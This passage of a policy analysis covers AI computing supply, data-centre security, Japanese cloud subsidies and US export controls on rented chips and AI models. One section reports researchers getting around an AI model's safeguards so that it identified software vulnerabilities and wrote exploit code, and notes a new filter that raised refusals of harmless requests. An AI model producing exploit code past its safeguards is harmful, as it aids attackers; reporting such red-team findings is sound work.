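The chips also attract thieves and spies because of what runs on them. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes data centres as unusually attractive targets because they hold sensitive data and controlled chips, and because their failure can cause widespread disruption. A developer's model may have cost more to train than the building is worth, and a thief can copy its weights without interrupting any service. A law that required reports only of interruptions would miss the theft. The British bill would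 also require reports of significant security breaches that cause no immediate disruption.

Military use of commercial clouds raises the risk further, because it gives enemies more reason to attack data centres that banks and hospitals also use. The US armed forces run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though they did not disclose whether the March strikes affected it.

### American checks on investors, equipment and customers

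In the United States, security checks can begin before a data centre is built. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review a foreign company's stake in the project, even a minority one. It can also review property deals near listed military sites and in certain ports. The law firm WilmerHale advises developers to allow time for a review.

The firm also tells them to identify who makes their power, cooling, control and network equipment, and who writes and updates its software. In October 2026 attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing shops to throw away stock. A similar attack on cooling equipment could shut down a data centre even if the attackers never reached its servers.

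Britain may soon have a stronger power over equipment. Amendments to the cyber bill in August 2026 would let a senior minister order a data centre to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove machines already installed. The minister could do this without publicly naming the supplier (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Secrecy might help the government protect its intelligence, but other operators could go on buying the same equipment, and the supplier would find it hard to defend itself.

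American operators also have to consider their customers and staff. The Justice Department's Data Security Program limits access to sensitive data by people and companies linked to countries of concern, including access through jobs, investments and supply contracts. WilmerHale also recommends using BIS's warning signs for advanced chips in know-your-customer checks on tenants and cloud customers.

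### Why a reliable provider can still serve a forbidden customer

Suppose a data centre near London rents 5,000 advanced chips to a company in Beijing and some ordinary servers to a hospital. Under the British bill, Ofcom would check that the site had reliable power and good defences, which would protect both tenants. The Beijing company's identity would matter only if it endangered the site's security. BIS, by contrast, would focus on the chips rented to that company, which could require an export licence, and would have no interest in the hospital's servers.

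The two approaches also cover different companies. The four providers that the Treasury designated do not include CoreWeave or Nscale, the British provider that rented chips to ByteDance. The Treasury designates providers based on how much British finance depends on them, and a company can own a large number of chips without having any banks as customers.

Cutting off a cloud customer can cause an outage for the people who depend on it. On 19 May 2026 an automated system at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses, and many of Railway's own customers went offline. A regulator enforcing export controls that wants a customer cut off quickly may not know who depends on that customer. A regulator responsible for keeping services running would want notice and a plan for moving those users elsewhere, which would give a customer barred from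 using the chips more time with them.

The continuity laws could still help export officials by producing better records. The European registers cover only finance, but they show which companies depend on which suppliers. Ofcom would at first collect little more than each operator's name, address and contacts, but ministers could require more through later regulations. If they added the number of advanced chips at each site, Ofcom would have the kind of inventory that BIS lacks for most data centres abroad.

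## How governments use cloud providers to secure a national supply of computing power

Japan buys its most advanced AI chips from an American company and rents much of its computing power from American cloud providers. In 2024 the Japanese government offered domestic providers up to 114.6 billion yen to install more of those chips in Japan and rent them out. Cloud providers are critical to a country in this position because many of its researchers and businesses have no other way to use advanced chips.

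### Why a state might pay a provider instead of buying chips

A university that trains one model may need 2,000 chips for two months and almost none for the rest of the year. If the state bought the chips for the university, most would sit idle for the other ten months. A cloud provider can rent the same chips to a start-up in the third month, and it already has the engineers, building and billing system. It also pays any part of the cost that a government subsidy doesn't cover.

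*プログラムに係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023), the cloud policy of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, similarly describes a shortage of advanced computers so severe that only some companies could use them. The ministry wanted start-ups to have access too. It also noted that the cost per user falls as a cloud grows, which favours the companies that are already largest.

The state could also stockpile chips. Japan stockpiles fertiliser under the same economic security law, according to the Cabinet Office's *特定重要物資の主な支援措置の内容及び認定済計画数*, but AI chips would lose much of their value within a few years. METI keeps stockpiling and other direct state action as a fallback if it can't expect private companies to secure the supply.

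A government that pays a cloud provider gets a promise of capacity but doesn't own the chips, so the supply it secures depends on what it makes the provider promise.

### How cloud software came under Japan's economic security law

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government name "specified critical products" and support companies that make their supply more secure. The list includes antibiotics, batteries, ship parts, semiconductors and "cloud programs", which METI defines as the software in systems that let other people process information on a provider's computers over a network.

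Japan designated cloud software, although most of the 2024 money was for computers. METI reasons that this software controls the servers and data centres and determines what the service can do. Companies need advanced computers to develop it, so the ministry counts the computers as production equipment, much as a car maker's subsidy might cover its robots. In the February 2024 application round, METI accepted only plans to install computers for AI.

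To justify the designation, METI had to show that Japan depended too heavily on foreign suppliers. Companies with their main cloud operations in Japan had about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and their share was falling. Three American companies and one Chinese company held about 70% of the world market. METI feared that the remaining Japanese providers would leave the business and the country would lose its expertise. A foreign provider might then cut off its service, or somebody might gain improper access to data Japan could not protect.

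The evidence that Japan depends on foreign providers is much stronger than the evidence that anyone would cut it off. The policy cites no case of a foreign provider doing so.

METI decides whether a provider is domestic based only on where it develops or runs its cloud, whereas BIS looks at where the provider is headquartered. Under METI's wording, a foreign-owned company with its main cloud operations in Japan might qualify, though the providers that received the large AI subsidies in 2024 were Japanese.

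### Which providers Japan paid

The University of Tokyo received the first certification for cloud programs in April 2023, according to *経済安全保障推進法に基づく認定供給確保計画一覧*, a list from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). That July, METI offered the telecommunications and technology group SoftBank up to 5.3 billion yen, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government announces financial aid to Softbank for its cloud program*.

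Much larger sums followed in spring 2024. METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024) lists five projects, and Global Trade Alert's *Government announces JPY 42.1 billion to support the development of computing power* also reports SoftBank's second award.

| Provider | Date in 2024 | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 15 April | 50.1 |
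| SoftBank | 10 May | 42.1 |
| KDDI | 19 April | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 19 April | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI fukushima | 19 April | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 15 April | 1.93 |

Sakura and SoftBank could receive 80% of the money. The six awards were worth about $730 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly a thousandth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. Japan's subsidies could keep a few domestic alternatives in business, though they were too small to match those companies' spending.

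In March 2026, Japan's Digital Agency chose Sakura Internet as the first domestic provider of the cloud shared by central and local government, alongside four American companies, as Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as “Govt Cloud” Provider* (2026) reports. The agency had previously selected only American companies because of its strict technical requirements.

### What the providers must do in return

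A provider whose machines were to start work by September 2025 had to offer at least 0.75 exaflops (0.75 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) at 16-bit precision. The minimum is 7.5 exaflops for machines starting between then and March 2028.

The smallest cluster that Japan would subsidise has 0.75 exaflops of computing power, equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This happens to equal BIS's November 2026 threshold for serving Chinese companies, which is 12,000,000 TPP, or 750,000 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits. A foreign data centre can therefore rent a cluster of this size to Chinese companies, but no larger, without needing a US licence for its chips.

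Providers must also plan for at least 100 users, manage the service mainly from Japan and charge less than the market price for similar machines. They must keep the machines in service for at least three years, a period METI chose because computing technology changes quickly. In a supply crisis, they must try to add capacity. If the minister withdraws a provider's certification, the provider may have to repay the subsidy to NEDO, the public agency that administers the money.

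Some of these conditions are loose. A provider could reach 100 users with small accounts while one customer used most of the chips, and the policy sets no minimum discount from the market price. The duty to add capacity in a crisis would be hard to meet if the crisis were a shortage of imported chips.

According to the application form from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the ministry scores applications by multiplying the computing power available for developing Japanese AI models by how long the provider will offer it. It favours the plans with the largest totals. One exaflop for two years would therefore count the same as two exaflops for one year.

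The provider may use some of the machines itself. The example on the form assigns half the computing power to rentals and half to the applicant's own language model. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions planned to train a model with 390 billion parameters on the group's machines (SB Intuitions, *Further Capital Spending and Expansion of AI Computing Platforms by SoftBank Corp*, 2024). Such use still supports Japanese AI, but it also makes the subsidised provider a competitor of the start-ups that rent from it.

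The certified providers had installed about 9.8 exaflops of computing power by March 2025, and METI expected about 60 by March 2028, according to a METI official's presentation, *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (Akimoto, 2025). If METI measured these totals at 16-bit precision, they equal about 9,900 and 61,000 H100 chips. The 2028 figure would be about 2% of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That would be enough for Japanese developers to train specialised models, but not to compete with those two companies in scale.

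### Subsidising the customer

Japan also helps developers pay for cloud computing. In the first round of its GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, the government covered fees only for Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so Japanese developers began building national models on American clouds while domestic providers were still installing their chips. In later rounds, developers could choose any provider, and the government paid two-thirds of the fees for smaller companies and half for large ones. Akimoto counts 53 projects over three rounds.

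India relies more heavily on cheap rentals. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private providers own the chips and compete to join the scheme, while the government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved users. By late 2025 the government had signed up providers with more than 38,000 chips and quoted an average price of about 65 rupees per chip per hour, well under a US dollar. At that price, 1,000 chips for 30 days would cost 46.8 million rupees, or a little over $500,000. The total includes both H100s and weaker chips, so it is a poor guide to how large a model Indian developers could train.

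South Korea offers small and medium-sized companies vouchers that cover up to 80% of their cloud fees, Digital Today reports. The scheme is meant to help them adopt cloud services in general, and it includes products such as software for managing subscriptions.

Vouchers lower customers' bills but don't directly increase the supply of chips. If a country's advanced chips are already fully booked, the subsidy may only raise prices or lengthen the queue, unless providers order more chips. Japan's capital subsidies address the shortage directly, though providers could struggle to find enough customers. India's scheme gives providers some assurance of demand before they buy chips.

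### Europe's dispute over foreign-run data centres

In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It planned up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to make data centres easier to build. Each gigafactory would have more chips than the number of H100s needed to meet Japan's 2028 target.

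Governments disagree about who should run data centres on their territory. American providers can build quickly, and German law applies to any data centre in Germany, whoever owns it. Amazon has tried to go beyond complying with local law by setting up a separate European cloud, starting in the German state of Brandenburg, which it staffs with EU residents.

Critics reply that the parent company still has to obey American courts. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. France promotes its own security certificate, SecNumCloud, which limits non-European ownership of the provider. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate a large share of the existing supply, so much of it would not qualify if other governments set the same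 limit.

Whether to require a locally owned provider should depend on the use. A ministry with secret files has good reason to insist on local ownership, even if it gets older machines. But a start-up that needs 5,000 chips next month can't get them from a sovereign provider that has only 500. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) take a similar view in *Sovereign by necessity?*, an analysis of how countries depend on foreign AI. They ask which capabilities a state controls and what that control costs, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition.

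### China tells providers which chips to buy

China's government uses its cloud companies to create demand for Chinese chips. The policy is part of what Brookings describes as an aggressive drive for self-sufficiency in nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing often gives such instructions privately, so outsiders can't be sure how widely officials applied them.

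A large cloud provider's order gives a Chinese chip maker revenue, and the provider's engineers find faults in the chips and adapt their software to the new hardware. But these chips are usually slower than Nvidia's best, so the provider may need more of them and more electricity for the same job.

Renting computing power abroad lets a company avoid part of this burden. Alibaba can help build the market for Chinese chips at home while its engineers use Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule makes renting abroad harder, so it may move more work onto domestic chips than Beijing's own instructions did.

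### The American order of June 2026

Until June 2026, METI's fear that a foreign supplier might suddenly cut off access was largely hypothetical for allied countries. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find weaknesses in their own software.

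Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

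The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and fair legal process.

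The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

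Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July, but customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds had to wait for access to return on each one. They were told this would happen "as quickly as possible" but were given no date.

### A different theory of remote access

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters usually concern specific foreign parties, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it, apart from the unenforced control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule.

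Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two weak points in the legal case for the department's order. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. The department also treated access to a running model as a release of controlled technology, although its Bureau of Industry and Security had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

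Five months later, BIS took a more cautious approach to rented chips by controlling the hardware rather than the rental. A court could therefore uphold the November rule even if it rejected the reasoning behind the June letter.

### What other governments learned

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a foreign government can now withdraw a leading model without notice, and that customers usually have no contractual remedy. Ordinary continuity plans offered little help. A bank can prepare for a fire at its provider's data centre, but the provider can't restore a service that the law requires it to shut down. The first order made no exception for allies, and France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

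Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to respond to AI much as they did to GPS. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries may turn to Chinese suppliers, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Losing two models for eighteen days gives a company only a modest reason to rebuild its software, but a government planning the defence of its power grid for the next decade has to consider a longer interruption.

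The cheapest protection is a model whose weights anyone can download, which no foreign government could switch off. China's Moonshot AI announced such a model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would fit in three standard servers with eight H100s apiece. A Japanese provider with a cluster of the minimum subsidised size could run about 30 copies. In tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, so it would be a weaker substitute for security work.

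China could still stop its companies from releasing the next version. Most countries could not train a replacement at home, because the cost of the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller states to secure the means to run models, pool computing power with their neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access.

### National clouds full of foreign chips

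A country with a domestic cloud provider still depends on a foreign supplier if all the provider's chips come from that supplier. The four recent expansions that Akimoto lists, at Sakura, SoftBank, GMO and Highreso, all used Nvidia's products. SoftBank opened another cluster in December 2025 with 1,224 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and plans for more than 4,000, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). SB Intuitions uses the cluster to develop Sarashina, which it calls a "homegrown" language model.

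American rules still apply to those chips in Japan, so Sakura would probably need a BIS licence for a large rental to a Chinese company, even though the Japanese state helped pay for the machines.

Owning the machines still gives a country more time than renting a foreign model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. If the United States stopped selling chips to Japan, the chips already there would keep working. At the replacement rate recorded at the American research centre mentioned earlier, a provider with 10,000 chips might lose about 45 in the first year.

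Japan's growth plans would suffer much sooner. In March 2025, its certified providers had about a sixth of the computing power that METI expected by 2028, and they needed more imported chips to supply the rest.

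## What restricting rented computing power achieves and costs

A developer that loses half its computing power needs twice as long to train the same model, if nothing else changes. Training a model takes a certain number of operations, so the time it takes is that number divided by the operations the developer's chips can perform each day:

new training time = old training time ÷ (1 − share of computing power lost)

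Losing a fifth of the chips would stretch a three-month training run to 3.75 months, and losing four fifths would stretch it to fifteen.

The formula assumes that the same model is trained in the same way, but the developer could train a smaller one on less data instead. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer with half its chips could still finish on time if it cut both by about 30%. The restriction would then weaken the model instead of delaying it, and outsiders would find lost capability harder to measure than a delay.

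### What Moonshot and Z.AI expect

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to at least double if it can no longer rent chips abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a summary of the same reporting, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). It announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would come in January 2027 after a six-month gap or in July 2027 after a twelve-month gap.

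A doubling of the gap fits the formula if Moonshot gets half its computing power abroad and spends all six months training. But some of that time is probably spent preparing data and testing. If training takes only three of the six months, it would have to take nine months to double the gap, and Moonshot would have to lose two thirds of its computing power. Either way, the forecast implies that the company depends heavily on foreign data centres.

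This is only a forecast from unnamed people familiar with the matter. A developer might exaggerate the damage in order to support a provider's licence application or prepare investors for a slow year. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, which the November rule does not impose. Moonshot can still rent up to the threshold from each provider, and BIS may license more. Providers that were already serving Moonshot above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

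The evidence from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is harder to interpret. The company missed its planned November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The new chip restrictions had been in force for only a week, so they are unlikely to have caused that delay, but the same source said they could push the launch to early 2027 or later.

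The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also attributes Chinese developers' difficulties to both the export rule and the safeguards adopted by OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese models arrive late in 2027, it will be hard to say how much of the delay came from the rule and how much from the safeguards, which the two companies had their own commercial reasons to adopt.

Developers also need chips to serve their users. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 4,000 to serve customers, leaving 6,000 for training. If it loses 5,000 chips and keeps 4,000 serving customers, only 1,000 remain for training. Training then takes six times as long, whereas the simple formula would have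 predicted a doubling because the developer lost half its chips.

### What could replace the rented chips

Chinese chips are the obvious replacement. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55–75% below that of Nvidia's H100. A developer would therefore need 2.2 to 4 of them to replace each H100, plus extra electricity and networking. However, a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP calls another Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, comparable to the H100.

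The supply of Huawei's chips may be a tighter limit than their speed. The committee cites US officials' estimate that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. It also cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through the provider Aolani Cloud. Even if each B200 did only as much work as an H100, replacing them would take 80,000 to 144,000 chips of the kind Garcia Herrero describes, or 40–72% of Huawei's estimated maximum for the year.

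Huawei's output has probably grown since then. But SMIC, China's leading foundry, also has to make chips for phones and cars, and the committee found that China had almost no domestic supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It is also getting harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips fall under US controls unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to show this for Chinese designers' chips.

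The United States itself may supply a larger replacement. Beijing has allowed Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy Nvidia's H200, and the committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of the chips could reach leading Chinese companies. By the US measure of processing performance, that is more than 500 times the rented computing power that triggers the November rule. The committee does not name Moonshot as an approved buyer, so Moonshot might have to rent H200s from one of the three companies. The chips may not all arrive, since Tan described Beijing's response to the American offer as lukewarm.

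Smuggled chips are a much more expensive substitute for rented ones. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. If the server holds the usual eight chips, the same money would rent eight B300s for almost seven years at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour.

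Buyers with no legal alternative may pay that anyway. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, cite an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on charges of routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. But at the Shenzhen price, $1 billion would buy only about 2,350 B300s, far fewer than ByteDance was using at Aolani.

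A foreign provider could also escape the rule by using chips made without any US technology, but Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. Even if Huawei had some to spare, a Beijing developer would gain little by renting them in Johor when it could use them at home. For now, this route adds almost nothing to China's computing power. The longer-term concern is that data centres in South-East Asia could switch to Chinese chips for their other customers.

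More efficient training can offset the loss of rented computing power without new hardware. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the operations, it can lose half its chips and still finish on time. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size, but a model's size is only a rough guide to the computing power used to train it.

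More efficient methods may get a restricted developer back on schedule without helping it catch up with American developers, who can adopt many of the same methods. Some of the savings in computing power have come from distillation, which American companies are making harder.

### Who loses money

Data centres in Asia are already looking for customers to replace Chinese ones. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York exchange for AI computing power, told Bloomberg that providers with excess capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". On his company's index, the hourly rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. A year earlier it was $4.55.

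At the lower price, an operator with 1,000 B300s would earn about $4.6 million less over a year if all the chips stayed rented, and would lose about $63 million in income if they stood idle. Judging by the price so far, operators seem able to find other customers, though perhaps on worse terms. But the price comes from a single index, and some of the fall may have happened before BIS published the rule on 16 November.

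Nvidia's immediate losses are probably small. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so if one buyer cancels, Nvidia can sell the chips to another. American developers may benefit, because computing power intended for their Chinese competitors is now available to them.

The countries that host the data centres have more at stake. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told him that projects with mostly Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously, thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen", though investors can still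 change their plans.

Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Since 2023, data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which are shared among several banks. South-East Asian banks made 31% of those loans, the largest known share. Any losses from restrictions could fall on these banks and also on Americans, because US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators.

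Companies bear compliance costs even when BIS would not object to the customer. Exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and sales to exempt American companies in the five licensed countries require monthly reports. The rule also affects fairly small customers. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. He thinks that is enough chips to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. The number is at least three times the threshold, so the data centre would now need a licence to keep serving INF Tech.

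### How the host countries and China responded

Singapore said it was studying the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia also advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve them (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*).

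Malaysia has an economic reason to cooperate, since American companies were its largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with about 38 billion from China. Even so, Tan expected such controls to worsen relations with South-East Asian countries because they extend American authority over data centres in other countries.

China objected the day after BIS published the rule. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

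China's complaint has some force. An American agency can block an agreement between a Malaysian provider and a Chinese customer, even if both their governments allow it, because the provider's chips are subject to US export law. The United States answers that the provider knew this when it bought the chips. That argument is stronger for chips sold after the rule than for chips bought when such rentals were legal.

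The threat of countermeasures is credible because China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. The US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Garcia Herrero, more than a month before existing providers must have their licences.

### What Washington might stop seeing

American intelligence agencies may lose a source of information if Chinese developers leave foreign clouds, but its value is hard to judge. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that providers do not publish the total computing power China rents, if they track it, and reports no known case of a provider sharing that figure with the US government. The government therefore seems to have few routine records to lose, though its agencies may collect information in secret.

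BIS could even learn more about Chinese customers under the new licensing rules, because a provider that applies to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese company has to say who the customer is and what it wants. BIS had no general way of learning this before. But if most providers drop their Chinese customers instead of applying, BIS won't get this information, and the developers will move to data centres in China that US officials cannot inspect. The number of applications BIS receives by February will be an early sign of which is happening.

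### Whether renting has proved safer than selling

Supporters of renting argue that a provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, while a customer who buys them keeps them. Moonshot's forecast supports this argument, since the company expects its release gap to double if it loses its rented chips. The United States could not cut off access to 400,000 H200s in the same way once they were in China.

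Cutting off access to rented chips does not remove models already trained on them. Moonshot prefers to train on rented chips abroad, so it may well have trained Kimi K3 on them, and it designed K3 for anyone to download. Ending the rental might delay Kimi K4 but would not affect K3.

Renting is therefore safer than selling the same chips to the same company. But the United States refused to sell China its best chips while leaving their rental unregulated, so each rented B200 added to the computing power China had. Current policy is odd in the opposite way, because BIS may now license H200 sales, which it can't undo, while it restricts rentals, which it could end later. If reversibility were the main concern, BIS would refuse the sales and license some of the rentals. The best argument for the current policy is that the rented chips are newer and faster than the ones for sale.

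### Strict limits, open markets or better records

In *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kurland (2026) considers the rule's effects on industry and on competition with China. Most of the disagreement is about how the two effects are connected.

The House Select Committee makes the strongest case for strict limits. A chip can train the same model in Malaysia as in Shanghai, so the committee wants the law to treat remote access like an export. It argues that Chinese developers use American chips abroad for their most advanced training and leave simpler work to Chinese chips at home. If that is right, cutting off access abroad would affect the work that the controls were meant to slow. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US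 export controls. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also supports the bill but criticizes the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow.

Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. An engineer who has spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips has a good reason to keep using them, and denying that engineer access gives Huawei a customer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also warned that the earlier rule could produce "an alternate AI stack" led by China.

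Nvidia's argument is weaker for Chinese developers than for everyone else. Beijing is already telling its companies to buy domestic chips, so they are likely to move away from Nvidia as soon as they can, whatever the United States does about rentals. The governments of Indonesia and Brazil have no such policy, so American rules could affect whether developers there move away from Nvidia once China has chips to export.

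A third group would start by collecting better records. *Weekly*, a newsletter on chip policy, backs a proposal by Ramzanali for cloud providers to verify who uses their machines and report this to the federal government. Both the Biden administration and the first Trump administration proposed versions of the idea. Ordinary rentals could continue while officials learned how much computing power Chinese companies used, which would give them better evidence for any later restriction.

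Reporting would cost little compared with the investment at risk in Malaysia, and it would let both sides answer a question that neither can answer now. But it would not stop anyone from renting chips. If BIS learned from a report that ByteDance was renting 36,000 B200s, it would still have to decide whether to allow it. Tan suggests a compromise in which companies on the Entity List and their affiliates face strict identity checks, audits begin above a certain amount of computing power, and BIS examines licence applications only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That limit would be far above the present threshold and would spare a customer like INF Tech.

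### Regulating something other than the provider

Governments could also concentrate on the sale of chips, on particular customers, on AI models or on the hardware itself.

| Target | What the government can detect | What it can stop | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The declared buyer and destination | Purchases by barred companies, but not rentals | Chipmakers and buyers waiting for licences |
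| Cloud provider | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Large rentals | Data-centre operators, their lenders and host countries |
| Customer | Dealings with named companies and known subsidiaries | Supplies to those companies, until they use a new name | The listed companies and their suppliers |
| AI model | Suspicious use of a hosted model | Access to that model, but not to downloaded copies | The model's developer and its users |
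| Chip hardware | Where a chip is | Use of a chip outside an approved place | Chipmakers and data-centre owners |

Barring only named customers does the least damage to everyone else. Tan reports that at least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Barring those eleven would still let a Chinese bank or carmaker rent what it liked. But a barred organisation can set up a new company in a few days. A customer list therefore still depends on checks by providers, because only they are likely to notice that a new customer resembles a barred one.

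Controls on models can work where controls on chips do not. The House committee notes that a Chinese company with no advanced chips can still send questions to an American model and use the answers to train its own. Safeguards against this may already have delayed GLM-5.5, so the evidence that they slow Chinese developers is at least as good as the evidence for the November rule. The developers who run the models can add such safeguards without involving a data centre in Malaysia. However, a filter that blocks distillation may also block honest customers, which would hurt the developers themselves.

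Hardware controls would stop a chip from working outside approved locations. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private mobile base station at each approved data centre. As in other signal-delay checks, a verifier times the chip's signed replies. If a reply arrives quickly enough, the chip gets permission to compute for a short period. If not, it stops when its current permission expires and resumes after it passes another check.

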